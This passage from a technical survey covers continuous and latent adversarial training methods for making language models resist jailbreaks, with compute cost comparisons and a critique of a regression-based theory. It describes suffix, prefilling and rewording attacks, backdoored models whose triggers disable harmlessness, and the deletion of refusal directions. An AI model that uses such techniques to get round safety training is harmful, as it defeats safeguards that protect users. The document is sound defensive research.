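This protection is indirect, because every prompt in CAPO's training data is harmful. The loss limits how far the model moves on those prompts, in the hope that its behavior on harmless ones will also stay close to the original. Comparison with the original model preserved capability only when the target was modest. When Xhonneux and colleagues raised $\beta$ from near zero to 0.5 on Gemma, which lowers the target, the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%.

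The original model always receives the prompt without the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking its input too made training unstable with the DPO loss. They suspect that the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt are roughly the ones the trained model should have, which would make them a better reference.

### Attacking hidden activations

A token's embedding is only the first in a series of vectors that the network computes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the attack to a later one. They split the model into its lower layers $f_\theta$, which turn the input into hidden activations, and its upper layers $g_\theta$, which turn the activations into an output. The attacker adds the shift in between:

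$$\min_\theta\sum_j\;\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_j)+\delta_j),\,y_j\big).$$

This is the standard min-max objective with the shift applied in a different place. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker tries only to make the correct output $y_j$ less likely, not to produce a particular bad answer. The trainer therefore needs no examples of harmful answers.

Casper and colleagues perturbed Llama 2 7B Chat's residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They chose the fourth of the model's 32 layers after trying several. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range of ordinary activations in the same batch, so that the attacker couldn't push the network into states irrelevant to its normal operation.

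Casper and colleagues attack hidden layers because the space of possible inputs is vast, while hidden activations represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form. A search over inputs might never find the trigger for a harmful behavior, but shifting the activations could set off the behavior directly, and training could then correct it. Some of the shifted activations correspond to no real input, which Casper and colleagues see as an advantage because it lets training cover failures that developers haven't found.

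Their experiments support this only partly. With an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under new kinds of attack. LAT improved this trade-off 68% more than attacking the pixels did. With a text classifier, LAT's advantage over attacking the embeddings was only about 1%.

Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, and planted eight backdoors, keywords that made it produce a set nonsense string. They then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone while perturbing either the embeddings or the hidden activations. The second method is latent adversarial training (LAT). They ran the experiment on two datasets. LAT was better than embedding perturbations at making the model forget harmful text on one dataset and about equal on the other. It removed the backdoors better on one dataset and worse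 on the other. Under some settings, training with either kind of perturbation strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer, and had no principled way to set the perturbation radius because the size of a shift in activations is hard to interpret.

### Targeted attacks on several layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied LAT to jailbreaks and gave the attacker a target. The attacker looks for the shift that minimizes

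$$-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less probable. A single shift can lower both terms, so attacking the refusal as well doesn't require a second search.

The trainer then swaps the two answers in this loss and updates the weights to minimize the result, which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The away term is the bounded one from R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues could not get a model that was both robust and useful with this term, but Sheshadri and colleagues did, so the bounded form can work with continuous attacks, at least with their data and settings.

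In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker shifts the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. Each layer has its own limit on the L2 norm (the ordinary length) of the shift. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and chose four spread evenly through the network. One backward pass gives the gradients at all four, so the extra layers add no passes.

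The attacker applies shifts only at the prompt's positions. The model processes the harmful answer during the attack but also processes the refusal during the weight update, so a shift at the answer's positions would apply to different text for the refusal than for the harmful answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues alternated the attacks on Llama 2 with normal fine-tuning on UltraChat to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. For Llama 3 8B they instead used a Kullback–Leibler penalty on UltraChat, which they found generally worked better, possibly because Llama 3's own answers are better than those in the dataset, so imitating the dataset would make the model worse.

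Their main method attacks the embeddings and the hidden layers together. They compared it with attacking the embeddings alone on Llama 2, and found that adding the hidden layers made the model more robust on average.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether LAT could remove backdoors when the trainer didn't know the trigger. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that switched off the model's harmlessness. Preference training alone did little to remove these backdoors, and made one of them stronger. Adding LAT greatly reduced the harmful behavior in all five. This fits the idea that perturbing a model's activations can set off a failure without finding the text that triggers it. But they compared LAT only with training that used no attack, and embedding attacks might have worked just as well.

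They hoped LAT would remove the internal circuitry behind harmful behavior, and describe their results as supporting this hypothesis but not confirming it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how Llama 2 7B's activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions after untargeted LAT at layer 4. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the original chat model and 49% after training on embedding attacks.

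LAT had therefore concentrated the model's representation of refusal, which made refusal easier to remove for someone with access to the model's internals. When Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction from each model's own activations and deleted it, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests and the model trained on embedding attacks refused 38%.

### Which parts of the training matter

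CAPO changes both the loss and the inputs, so its robustness could come from ordinary preference training. Xhonneux and colleagues checked this by training models with the same loss but no attack. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request, on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, so CAPO's robustness appears to depend on training on attacks. Another preference loss, negative preference optimization, did no better without attacks.

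The inner search doesn't have to be long. In a second test on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues trained against an attack that took a single step as large as the radius instead of ten smaller ones. GCG succeeded on 28 of the 40 requests before any adversarial training, 27 after training without an attack, 7 after ten-step training and 3 after one-step training, a drop of 62.5 points from the original model to the one-step model. The difference between one-step and ten-step training is too small to show that one step is better, and the one-step model lost slightly more on general benchmarks (2.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4). One-step training was tested only on Gemma and only against GCG, but if the result holds for other models and attacks, it could save most of the compute used by the inner search.

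Hu and colleagues later isolated the effect of the attack too, using much more varied training data. Their method, DAT, applies continuous attacks to harmful prompts written by a diffusion language model. When they trained Llama 3 8B on these prompts without the continuous attack, it was more vulnerable to both GCG and Best-of-N. GCG succeeded on 20% of requests, compared with 8% for the full method, and Best-of-N succeeded on 88%, compared with 0%.

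The direction of the shift seems to matter as well as its size. As a control, Casper and colleagues also trained on random shifts of the same length as the adversarial ones. LAT usually gave a better balance between ordinary performance and robustness, though the evidence comes mostly from classifiers.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama 3 8B. In the untargeted version, the attacker only tried to stop the model from refusing and didn't push it toward a harmful answer. Untargeted training reduced general performance less than targeted training did. The resulting model was comparably or slightly less robust to most test attacks, but much less robust to GCG and to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

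A likely explanation is that a model can fail to refuse in many ways, and most of them are harmless. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, and training against that teaches the model little about resisting a push toward compliance. GCG and prefilling both work by getting the model to begin a compliant answer, which is the failure that targeted training teaches it to resist. However, targeted training needs a harmful answer for every prompt, so the trainer has to know in advance what kind of behavior to prevent.

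The radius may matter less than the early papers suggest. Hu and colleagues set it to ten million, which in practice removes it, so that they had one less setting to tune. They limited the attacker by the number of steps instead, using 20 for both CAT and DAT on Llama 3 8B and 40 for DAT on Qwen2.5 14B. A fixed number of steps of a fixed size can only move an embedding so far, but the step size they list is 0.1, at least a hundred times larger than in the original CAT experiments. The attacker can probably move embeddings well outside the small balls that Xhonneux and colleagues used. Both CAT and DAT still produced usable models, so continuous training can work without a small radius.

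## How much compute each method uses

By counting forward and backward passes, Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2, a discrete method, takes 299 times as much compute as CAPO, a continuous one. This is the best-known estimate of what continuous training saves. Other researchers' GPU-hours and dollar costs correspond to a gap of about 10 to 40 times. Much of the disagreement comes from batch sizes, hardware and training settings, which have little to do with whether the attack is text or a shift in the embeddings.

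### Where the factor of 299 comes from

R2D2 runs five steps of GCG for each attacked prompt in an update. Each step is counted as 513 forward passes, nearly all of them to test candidate suffixes, and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so five steps take 2,570 passes. CAT and CAPO run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 20 passes. R2D2 therefore uses 128.5 times as many passes to find one attack.

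A whole run also includes the passes for the weight updates. Suppose each update uses $a$ attacked prompts and $u$ ordinary ones, and the attack runs for $K$ steps with $c$ forward passes each. Over $I$ updates, the total is

$$I\,\big[\underbrace{2(u+2a)}_{\text{weight update}}+\underbrace{aK(c+1)}_{\text{attack}}\big].$$

The attacked prompts count twice in the first term because the toward and away losses need separate runs, one on the refusal and one on the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues used these values:

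| | R2D2 | CAPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,000 | 360 | 780 |
| Attacked prompts per update | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| Ordinary prompts per update | 224 | 0 | 54 |
| Attacked prompts over the run, with repeats | 64,000 | 23,040 | 6,240 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 552,960 | 234,000 |
| R2D2's total as a multiple | | 299 | 708 |

Two small errors make the compute count too low for continuous training. CAT's batch of 64 has room for 56 ordinary prompts, not 54, which adds about 1% to its total. CAPO's loss uses the original model's probabilities for both answers, and recomputing them at every update would add about 8%.

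Only part of the ratio reflects the compute used per attack, because with these settings R2D2 also trains on almost three times as many attacked prompts as CAPO and ten times as many as CAT. Dividing each run's total passes by its number of attacked prompts gives about 2,590 passes per prompt for R2D2, 24 for CAPO and 37.5 for CAT. R2D2 therefore uses 108 times as many passes per prompt as CAPO and 69 times as many as CAT.

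By the same formula, the attack takes over 99% of the compute for R2D2, 83% for CAPO and 53% for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues write that the ten attack steps increase training time by an order of magnitude. Their own count gives a smaller increase, about sixfold for CAPO and twofold for CAT, because the weight updates also take passes. The one-step attack they tried on Gemma would cut CAPO's total by three quarters, to 138,240 passes, and CAT's by half.

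Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes in the same way for their experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat. By their count, R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training without any attack. Training with embedding attacks used 9 times as many, with or without additional attacks on four hidden layers. R2D2 therefore used about 729 times as many passes as LAT, close to the ratio between R2D2 and CAT.

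### Two descriptions of the R2D2 run

Xhonneux and colleagues took R2D2's batch size from the HarmBench code repository (256 examples, 32 of them attacked) and assumed 2,000 updates. In the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight test cases per update. They don't say whether that is eight in total or eight on each of their eight GPUs.

The choice matters a lot because nearly all of R2D2's passes go into the search. The table below applies the formula to all three possibilities, with 224 ordinary prompts per update in each case. The last column gives estimated search times, based on Mazeika and colleagues' figure of 20 minutes per test case on one A100. If that figure covers a 500-step search, each step takes 2.4 seconds.

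| R2D2 settings | Total passes | Multiple of CAPO | Multiple of CAT | Search time (A100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 updates, 32 attacked prompts | 165.6 million | 299 | 708 | 213 |
| 500 updates, 64 attacked prompts (eight per GPU) | 82.6 million | 149 | 353 | 107 |
| 500 updates, 8 attacked prompts (eight in total) | 10.5 million | 19 | 45 | 13 |

These rows are a sensitivity check rather than a corrected count, since the released model may have come from any of these settings. The plainest reading of the paper is eight in total, and the earlier figure of 20,000 GCG steps is based on that reading. It lowers the best-known ratio from 299 to 19.

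The run took 128 A100-hours, which suggests a batch of eight cases per GPU rather than eight in total. At eight per GPU, searching would take about 107 A100-hours, leaving a plausible 21 for the weight updates. Searching would take only 13 if the batch were eight in total, which would leave most of the run time unexplained.

This evidence is weak because the search may run at a different speed inside a training loop. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update with 32 attacked prompts at 1,567.8 seconds on one A100, or nearly 10 seconds per GCG step. At that speed, eight cases in total would take about 54 A100-hours, and eight per GPU would take about 435. Neither estimate matches the reported time.

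### Why a pass is a poor unit of cost

The count treats forward and backward passes as equal, although a backward pass takes more arithmetic. Over 99% of R2D2's passes are forward, while half of CAT's and CAPO's are backward. Counting each backward pass as two lowers R2D2's total from 299 to about 200 times CAPO's, and from 708 to about 470 times CAT's. This probably overcorrects, because CAT and CAPO train only adapters, so their backward passes can skip the gradients for most of the weights.

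Passes also differ in how fully they use a GPU. The 512 candidates in a GCG step don't depend on each other, so the GPU can process many of them at once. The ten steps of a continuous attack have to run one after another, because each starts from the shift the last one produced. A CAT batch has only eight attacked prompts, which leaves less work to run in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their pass count doesn't account for this kind of parallelism.

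R2D2 used about 729 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, so an average R2D2 pass took roughly a twentieth of the GPU time of an average LAT pass. Hardware may explain part of this difference, because the experiments used both A100s and the faster H100s.

Two papers on Vicuna-7B with the same first author show a similar pattern. Training on 20-token suffixes took about 400 seconds per update in Fu, Ding and colleagues' experiments, while CAT took about 16 seconds in Fu and Wang's later ones. Both methods attacked eight prompts at a time. The suffix search used roughly 260 times as many passes per update but took only about 24 times as long, assuming the two runs used similar GPUs.

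Ordinary prompts account for some of the remaining difference. They make up over a third of all passes in CAT, where each prompt can be up to 256 tokens long, but only about half a percent in R2D2, where the search uses most of the passes.

### GPU-hours and dollars

GPU-hours include all of these effects, and dollar costs also let us compare training on different GPUs. The most useful figures are in *MixAT*, where Dékány and colleagues estimated the cost of training Zephyr 7B with several methods. Their prices work out to about $1.50 per hour for an A100 and $5 per hour for an H200, a newer and faster GPU.

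| Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | 128 | 2,000 | $192.00 |
| CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | 13.3 | 760 | $20.00 |
| Persuasive rewordings only | 2 A100s | 2 h 50 min | 5.7 | 300 | $8.90 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 1.7 | 100 | $8.30 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 2.1 | 300 | $10.60 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 16 | 300 | $80.20 |

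R2D2 uses about 10 times as much compute as CAT here and 23 times as much as LAT. Counted in GPU-hours, it would use 77 times as much as LAT, but that count treats an hour on an A100 as equal to an hour on an H200.

Dékány and colleagues took the 16 hours for R2D2 from Mazeika and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. They list that time next to 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. The discrepancy doesn't change the compute estimate, which depends on the GPUs and the hours, but compute per update calculated from this row could be wrong by a factor of four.

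R2D2's $192 also paid for teaching a base model to hold a conversation, which the other methods skip. CAT starts from a model that another developer has already trained to do this. CAT also reduces memory use with low-rank adapters and 4-bit weights, which a trainer could try with suffix attacks too. Sheshadri and colleagues removed the first difference by starting R2D2 and LAT from the same chat model, so their factor of 36 is a better guide to how much compute the attack itself uses.

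The last two rows of the table show even more closely how much time a text search adds, because the hardware and the number of updates are the same. MixAT normally applies continuous attacks to persuasive rewordings and plain requests. In the second version, GCG suffixes replace 10% of these prompts, and each suffix comes from a 100-step search instead of the usual 500. This raises the training time from about 2 hours to 16. The paper's text gives the increase as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and the table supports the second. If the extra time grew in proportion, using GCG for every attacked prompt would take around 140 hours, almost 70 times as long as ordinary MixAT. R2D2 avoids most of this extra computation by continuing from stored suffixes.

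MixAT uses less compute than CAT in these estimates only because it runs for fewer updates. On two A100s, one MixAT update takes about 48 seconds and one CAT update about 32, but MixAT stops after 300 updates and CAT after 760. This saving is separate from MixAT's extra robustness, and CAT might also use less compute if 300 updates were enough for it.

Costs grow roughly in line with model size. CAT costs an estimated $57 on Qwen2.5 14B and $113 on Qwen2.5 32B, while MixAT costs an estimated $30 and $53. MixAT with GCG costs $243 on the 14B model, and Dékány and colleagues list no run with GCG on the larger one. These sums are small for a company that trains language models, so cost alone would hardly rule out discrete training for models of this size, though it limits how many versions an academic group can try.

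### Three very different costs for CAT

The reported cost of CAT varies widely, even between models of about the same size:

| Source | Model size | GPUs | Updates | Time per update | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 7B | 1 A100 | 780 | 3.2 s | about 42 min |
| Dékány and colleagues | 7B | 2 A100s | 760 | about 32 s | 6 h 40 min |
| Fu and Wang | 7B to 8B | not given with the times | 60 | 13 to 16 s | 13 to 16 min |

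The 42-minute figure is extrapolated from the time for one update. Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT with the public code for nearly the same number of updates, but used about 19 times as many GPU-hours. Because the figures for a single method vary this much, a twofold or threefold difference between methods from different papers is little evidence that one needs less compute than the other.

The 3.2 seconds for a CAT update may be too low. Xhonneux and colleagues list the same time for a CAPO update, although by their own count CAPO runs five times as many passes per update. CAPO's texts are shorter, at most 128 tokens instead of 256, but that could explain only part of the discrepancy. If their timings were right, an R2D2 update would take 490 times as long as a CAT update, and a 2,000-update R2D2 run would take 871 A100-hours, whereas Mazeika and colleagues needed 128 A100-hours.

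Fu and Wang's runs are short mainly because they stop after 60 updates. Each update uses eight attacked prompts, so a run uses 480 in total, about a thirteenth as many as in the original CAT. But each update takes four to five times as long as the one Xhonneux and colleagues timed. Fu and Wang also train a large adapter on the embedding layer, which might explain some of the difference.

Their singular-value regularization term adds 87 to 203 seconds to a run, an overhead of 9% to 25% for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 36% for Gemma 2B. They describe this overhead as low. It is modest compared with the compute a suffix search uses, but noticeable compared with the compute CAT uses.

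### Tuning and testing

None of these figures includes failed attempts. Xhonneux and colleagues report that their experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total, many times what it took to train the finished models. That total covers several models, ablations and evaluations, so one robust model should need less. But CAT has many settings to tune, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran a sweep to choose the perturbation bound in every experiment. When Dékány and colleagues retrained LAT on Llama 3 8B with the official code, they couldn't reproduce the robustness of the released model. Someone adopting a continuous method should therefore expect to need several training runs.

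Each of those runs needs testing against real text attacks, which requires the same slow search that continuous training avoids. At 20 minutes per request, running GCG on 40 HarmBench requests takes about 13 A100-hours, as much as Dékány and colleagues' CAT run. A developer who tried ten settings and tested each this way would use about 270 A100-hours, roughly twice as much as one R2D2 run. R2D2 also needs tuning and testing, and ten attempts would take over 1,400 A100-hours. With testing included, continuous training still uses only about a fifth as much compute as R2D2, instead of a tenth.

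Testing can take less compute if the developer screens most candidates with less demanding attacks and saves GCG for the last few. The test sets are small for the same reason: Xhonneux et al. and Dékány et al. both say that the compute needed to run attacks limited how many requests they could use.

### Robustness per unit of compute

A cheaper method is only better value if the resulting model is about as robust and as useful. One way to compare methods fairly is to plot attack success rate against GPU-hours at a fixed level of over-refusal. For a training budget of $h$ GPU-hours, let

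$$A(h)=\min_{\theta}\ \text{ASR}(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad \text{training time}(\theta)\le h\quad\text{and}\quad \text{over-refusal}(\theta)\le r.$$

Continuous and discrete adversarial training can be compared by the lowest attack success rate each reaches within a given compute budget while refusing at most a share $r$ of harmless requests. When this rate is plotted against the budget, the method with the lower curve gives more robustness for the same compute. Both methods would need the same starting model, GPUs and test attacks, preferably scored by the any-attack success rate.

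The limit on over-refusal rules out models that refuse everything. A low attack success rate can mislead, as it does for Mistral 7B in Fu and Wang's experiments. After less than 16 minutes of CAT, GCG's average success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. But the share of ordinary instructions on which a grading model preferred Mistral's answers to a reference model's also fell, from 91% to 16%. Win rate doesn't directly measure over-refusal, but few developers would accept that loss.

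The closest existing comparison is by Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B Chat with R2D2 and with LAT, repeating the training with three random seeds. For this model and the attacks they tested, LAT did as well as or better than R2D2 on all but one of their measures of performance and robustness, with about a thirty-sixth of the GPU-hours. The LAT model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests and the R2D2 model with 93.8%, so LAT's robustness didn't come from refusing more.

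Their comparison uses only one compute budget for each method, so it doesn't show how robustness changes with compute. R2D2 might have reached nearly the same robustness with half as many updates, in which case the ratio of 36 overstates how much compute it needs. LAT might also have stopped improving early. Dékány and colleagues' compute estimates also cover only one training length per method.

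Some experiments vary the compute within one kind of training. One-step CAPO used a quarter of the passes of ten-step CAPO and did no worse against GCG. In experiments by Fu, Ding and colleagues, lengthening the training suffixes from 20 tokens to 50 made training take about 50% longer but didn't improve protection against PAIR. The two results can't be compared directly because the models, attacks and scoring differ.

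A researcher could bring two adapter-trained models to about the same rate of over-refusal without more training, by scaling their adapter weights, and then compare their attack success rates. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the weights of a finished model's adapter by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Larger factors made the model harder to attack, and factors above 1 also made it refuse noticeably more. Finding factors that match the two models would require more testing.

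## Why training on perturbed embeddings might protect against real text

CAT and LAT make models harder to attack with text, but researchers can only partly explain why. The attacker in continuous training never searches over text, which reduces the compute needed but also makes it unclear why the training should help against text attacks.

### What the ball leaves out

A continuous attacker can only reach points within the radius $\epsilon$ of the prompt's own embeddings. The original CAT runs used a radius of 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. If we assume for simplicity that all embeddings are equally long, another token's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99875 with that of "cake" to fall inside the ball around it, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Two perpendicular embeddings are about 28 times the radius apart. The ball around the cake request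 therefore probably contains no real prompt except the request itself.

A much larger radius, like the one Hu and colleagues used, could make the ball large enough to include other tokens' embeddings, and therefore some rewordings of the same length. But a suffix attack adds tokens, and moving the request's eight embeddings doesn't add any, so the ball contains no suffix attack at any radius.

Robustness inside the ball therefore doesn't logically imply robustness to suffixes. A model could refuse the cake request whenever it receives exactly eight vectors and comply whenever it receives more. Every attack inside the ball would then fail, while any suffix would succeed because it adds vectors. Training is unlikely to produce such a model, but any protection against suffixes still has to come from how the network generalizes.

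Some experiments suggest that continuous and discrete attacks work quite differently. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), replacing an optimized embedding with the nearest real token often moves it so far that the attack stops working. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) covers attacks with soft prompts, which are optimized vectors placed in front of the request. A soft prompt of 80 vectors that worked on one model didn't work on others with the same embedding size, whereas text jailbreaks often transfer between models. This is only indirect evidence about training, because each model has its own embedding space. A soft prompt could fail on a second model even if it acted in the same way as a text attack within the first.

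### A theory based on regression

Fu and Wang gave the first theoretical analysis of why CAT works. They studied a linear transformer that learns regression from the examples in its prompt, the same kind of model that Fu and colleagues used in their earlier work on suffix length.

Example $i$ of the $N$ in a prompt is an input vector $x_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and its label $y_i=w^\top x_i$, where the random vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model predicts the label $y_q$ of a new input $x_q$. To give a continuous attacker something to perturb, Fu and Wang add a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$, so that each input enters the network as $W^E x_i$. The training problem is

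$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\tfrac12\big(\hat y(W^E x_1+\delta_1,\dots,W^E x_N+\delta_N)-y_q\big)^2 .$$

At test time the attacker can shift each of the last $M$ inputs, rather than their embeddings, by up to $\rho$. The robust risk $\mathcal R$ is the expected value of half the squared error under the worst such shift.

Fu and Wang can't solve the training problem exactly, so they replace its loss with an upper bound and minimize that. The resulting model predicts

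$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\,(W^E)^\top\Big(W^E\,\Gamma_N\Lambda\,(W^E)^\top+\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,I\Big)^{-1}W^E\Lambda\,x_q ,$$

where $\Gamma_N$ is close to $\Lambda$ when there are many examples. The radius appears in only one place, as a constant added to the diagonal of a matrix before the inversion. Ridge regression has the same form, and the effect is the same: a larger $\epsilon$ shrinks the prediction toward zero. A model that responds less to its examples is harder to mislead by altering them.

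The theorem bounds the risk of this model:

$$\mathcal R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M^2\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

- $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.
- $d$ is the dimension of the embeddings, which must not exceed that of the inputs.
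- $M$ and $\rho$ are the number of inputs the test attacker shifts and the size of each shift.
- $\epsilon$ is the radius used in training. It appears only in the denominator, so the bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows.

The printed theorem has $M$ instead of $M^2$ because the proof leaves out a factor of $M$ when adding up the shifts. The correction doesn't affect the role of $\epsilon$.

### The bound in numbers

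Suppose the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the embedding matrix is the number 1, and the prompt has 100 examples. The shrinkage factor is then $1/(1.02+\epsilon^2)$. The last lines of the proof, with $M^2$ restored, give the explicit bound

$$\mathcal R\;\le\;\frac{1.02+M^2\rho^2/N^2}{(1.02+\epsilon^2)^2}+1 .$$

We can also calculate the actual risk in this simple case. The table compares a weak attack, which shifts 20 of the inputs by up to 1, with a strong one, which shifts all 100 by up to 3.

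| Training radius ε | Weak attack: bound | Weak attack: actual risk | Strong attack: bound | Strong attack: actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 10.63 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 10.58 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.82 |

A larger radius protects the model against the strong attack but does harm against the weak attack, where the error from shrinking the prediction outweighs the protection. The bound falls in both cases, so a falling bound doesn't show that the model has become more robust.

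A model that always predicted zero would have a risk of 0.5 here, whatever the attacker did. The bound can never drop below 1, because its last term is a constant, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which equals 1 here. In general, this constant is twice the risk of always predicting zero, so the theorem can't guarantee that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt, which is roughly the regression counterpart of a model that refuses everything.

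The row for 0.05 matters because CAT's radii are small relative to the embeddings. At 5% of a typical embedding's size, neither the bound nor the actual risk changes much. If CAT protected models mainly through this kind of shrinkage, we would expect small radii to help very little.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem leaves out the two features of real text attacks that make CAT's protection against them puzzling, although Fu and Wang present it as a clear explanation of that protection. Its test attack shifts inputs continuously, whereas a user can only swap one token for another. The attack also adds nothing to the prompt, while the earlier theory of suffix length let the attacker append new examples.

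Shifting an input by $\delta$ moves its embedding by $W^E\delta$, a distance of at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value of $W^E$. Once $\epsilon$ is that large, the training ball contains every change the test attacker can make. In the numerical example, this happens at $\epsilon=1$ for the weak attack. The theorem therefore covers cases in which some robustness is unsurprising, and it has little bearing on attacks outside the ball.

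There is also a gap in how the proof handles the embedding matrix. Fu and Wang treat one term of the loss as a constant, but it depends on $W^E$, which the trainer is supposed to be optimizing. In the one-dimensional example, once the other weights are at their best values, the loss is

$$2-\frac{2(W^E)^2}{1.02\,(W^E)^2+\epsilon^2},$$

which keeps falling as $W^E$ grows. The trainer can reduce the loss without limit on $W^E$ by making the embeddings longer, until a shift of size $\epsilon$ hardly matters. The first term of the bound then no longer depends on $\epsilon$ either. The claim that a larger radius lowers the bound therefore holds only if the embedding matrix stays roughly the same.

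The remaining differences are easier to accept in a first theory, but they matter for chat models. The network has one layer and linear attention. The attacker tries to make the network output a wrong number, while a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer. Fu and Wang defend the comparison by pointing out that a language model also computes embeddings by multiplying a matrix by a vector that marks the chosen token. They also cite earlier evidence that linear attention shares some properties with nonlinear attention. These similarities make shrinkage a reasonable hypothesis for how CAT works, but they don't establish it.

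### ER-CAT

The theorem also suggests a change to the training method, which Fu and Wang call ER-CAT (embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training). Large singular values raise the numerator of the bound and a small minimum lowers the denominator, so the bound is lowest when the singular values are similar. With values of 1 and 1, the ratio $\sum\sigma_i^4/\sigma_{\min}^4$ is 2. With 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same mean, it is 82. ER-CAT therefore adds a penalty on their spread to the CAT loss:

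$$\mathcal L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2 .$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In training, the penalty lowered the largest singular value and raised the smallest, as intended, but Fu and Wang think it may not have reduced the spread enough.

Fu and Wang compared ER-CAT with their own version of CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and the older AdvBench. Four of the attacks (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a gradient-based method also named AutoDAN) add suffixes to the request, while DeepInception and PAIR change the wording around or within it. They sent each attack prompt to the model five times and averaged the results. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent against CAT, then against ER-CAT.

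| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 / 16.4 | 14.4 / 16.2 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 / 7.6 | 5.0 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 13.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 9.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
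| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 16.8 | 21.2 / 15.4 | 17.8 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 13.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 10.4 | 2.6 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 3.6 |

Attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT in 18 of the 36 comparisons, less often against CAT in 13, and equally often in five. The average success rate was 6.7% against ER-CAT, 7.6% against CAT and 39.5% against the original models. Most of ER-CAT's advantage comes from Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. On Vicuna, CAT resisted all six attacks better, and PAIR succeeded about twice as often against ER-CAT, although the ER-CAT model gave better answers to ordinary requests.

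These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and they list no CAT run with a weight of 0.1. A lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral.

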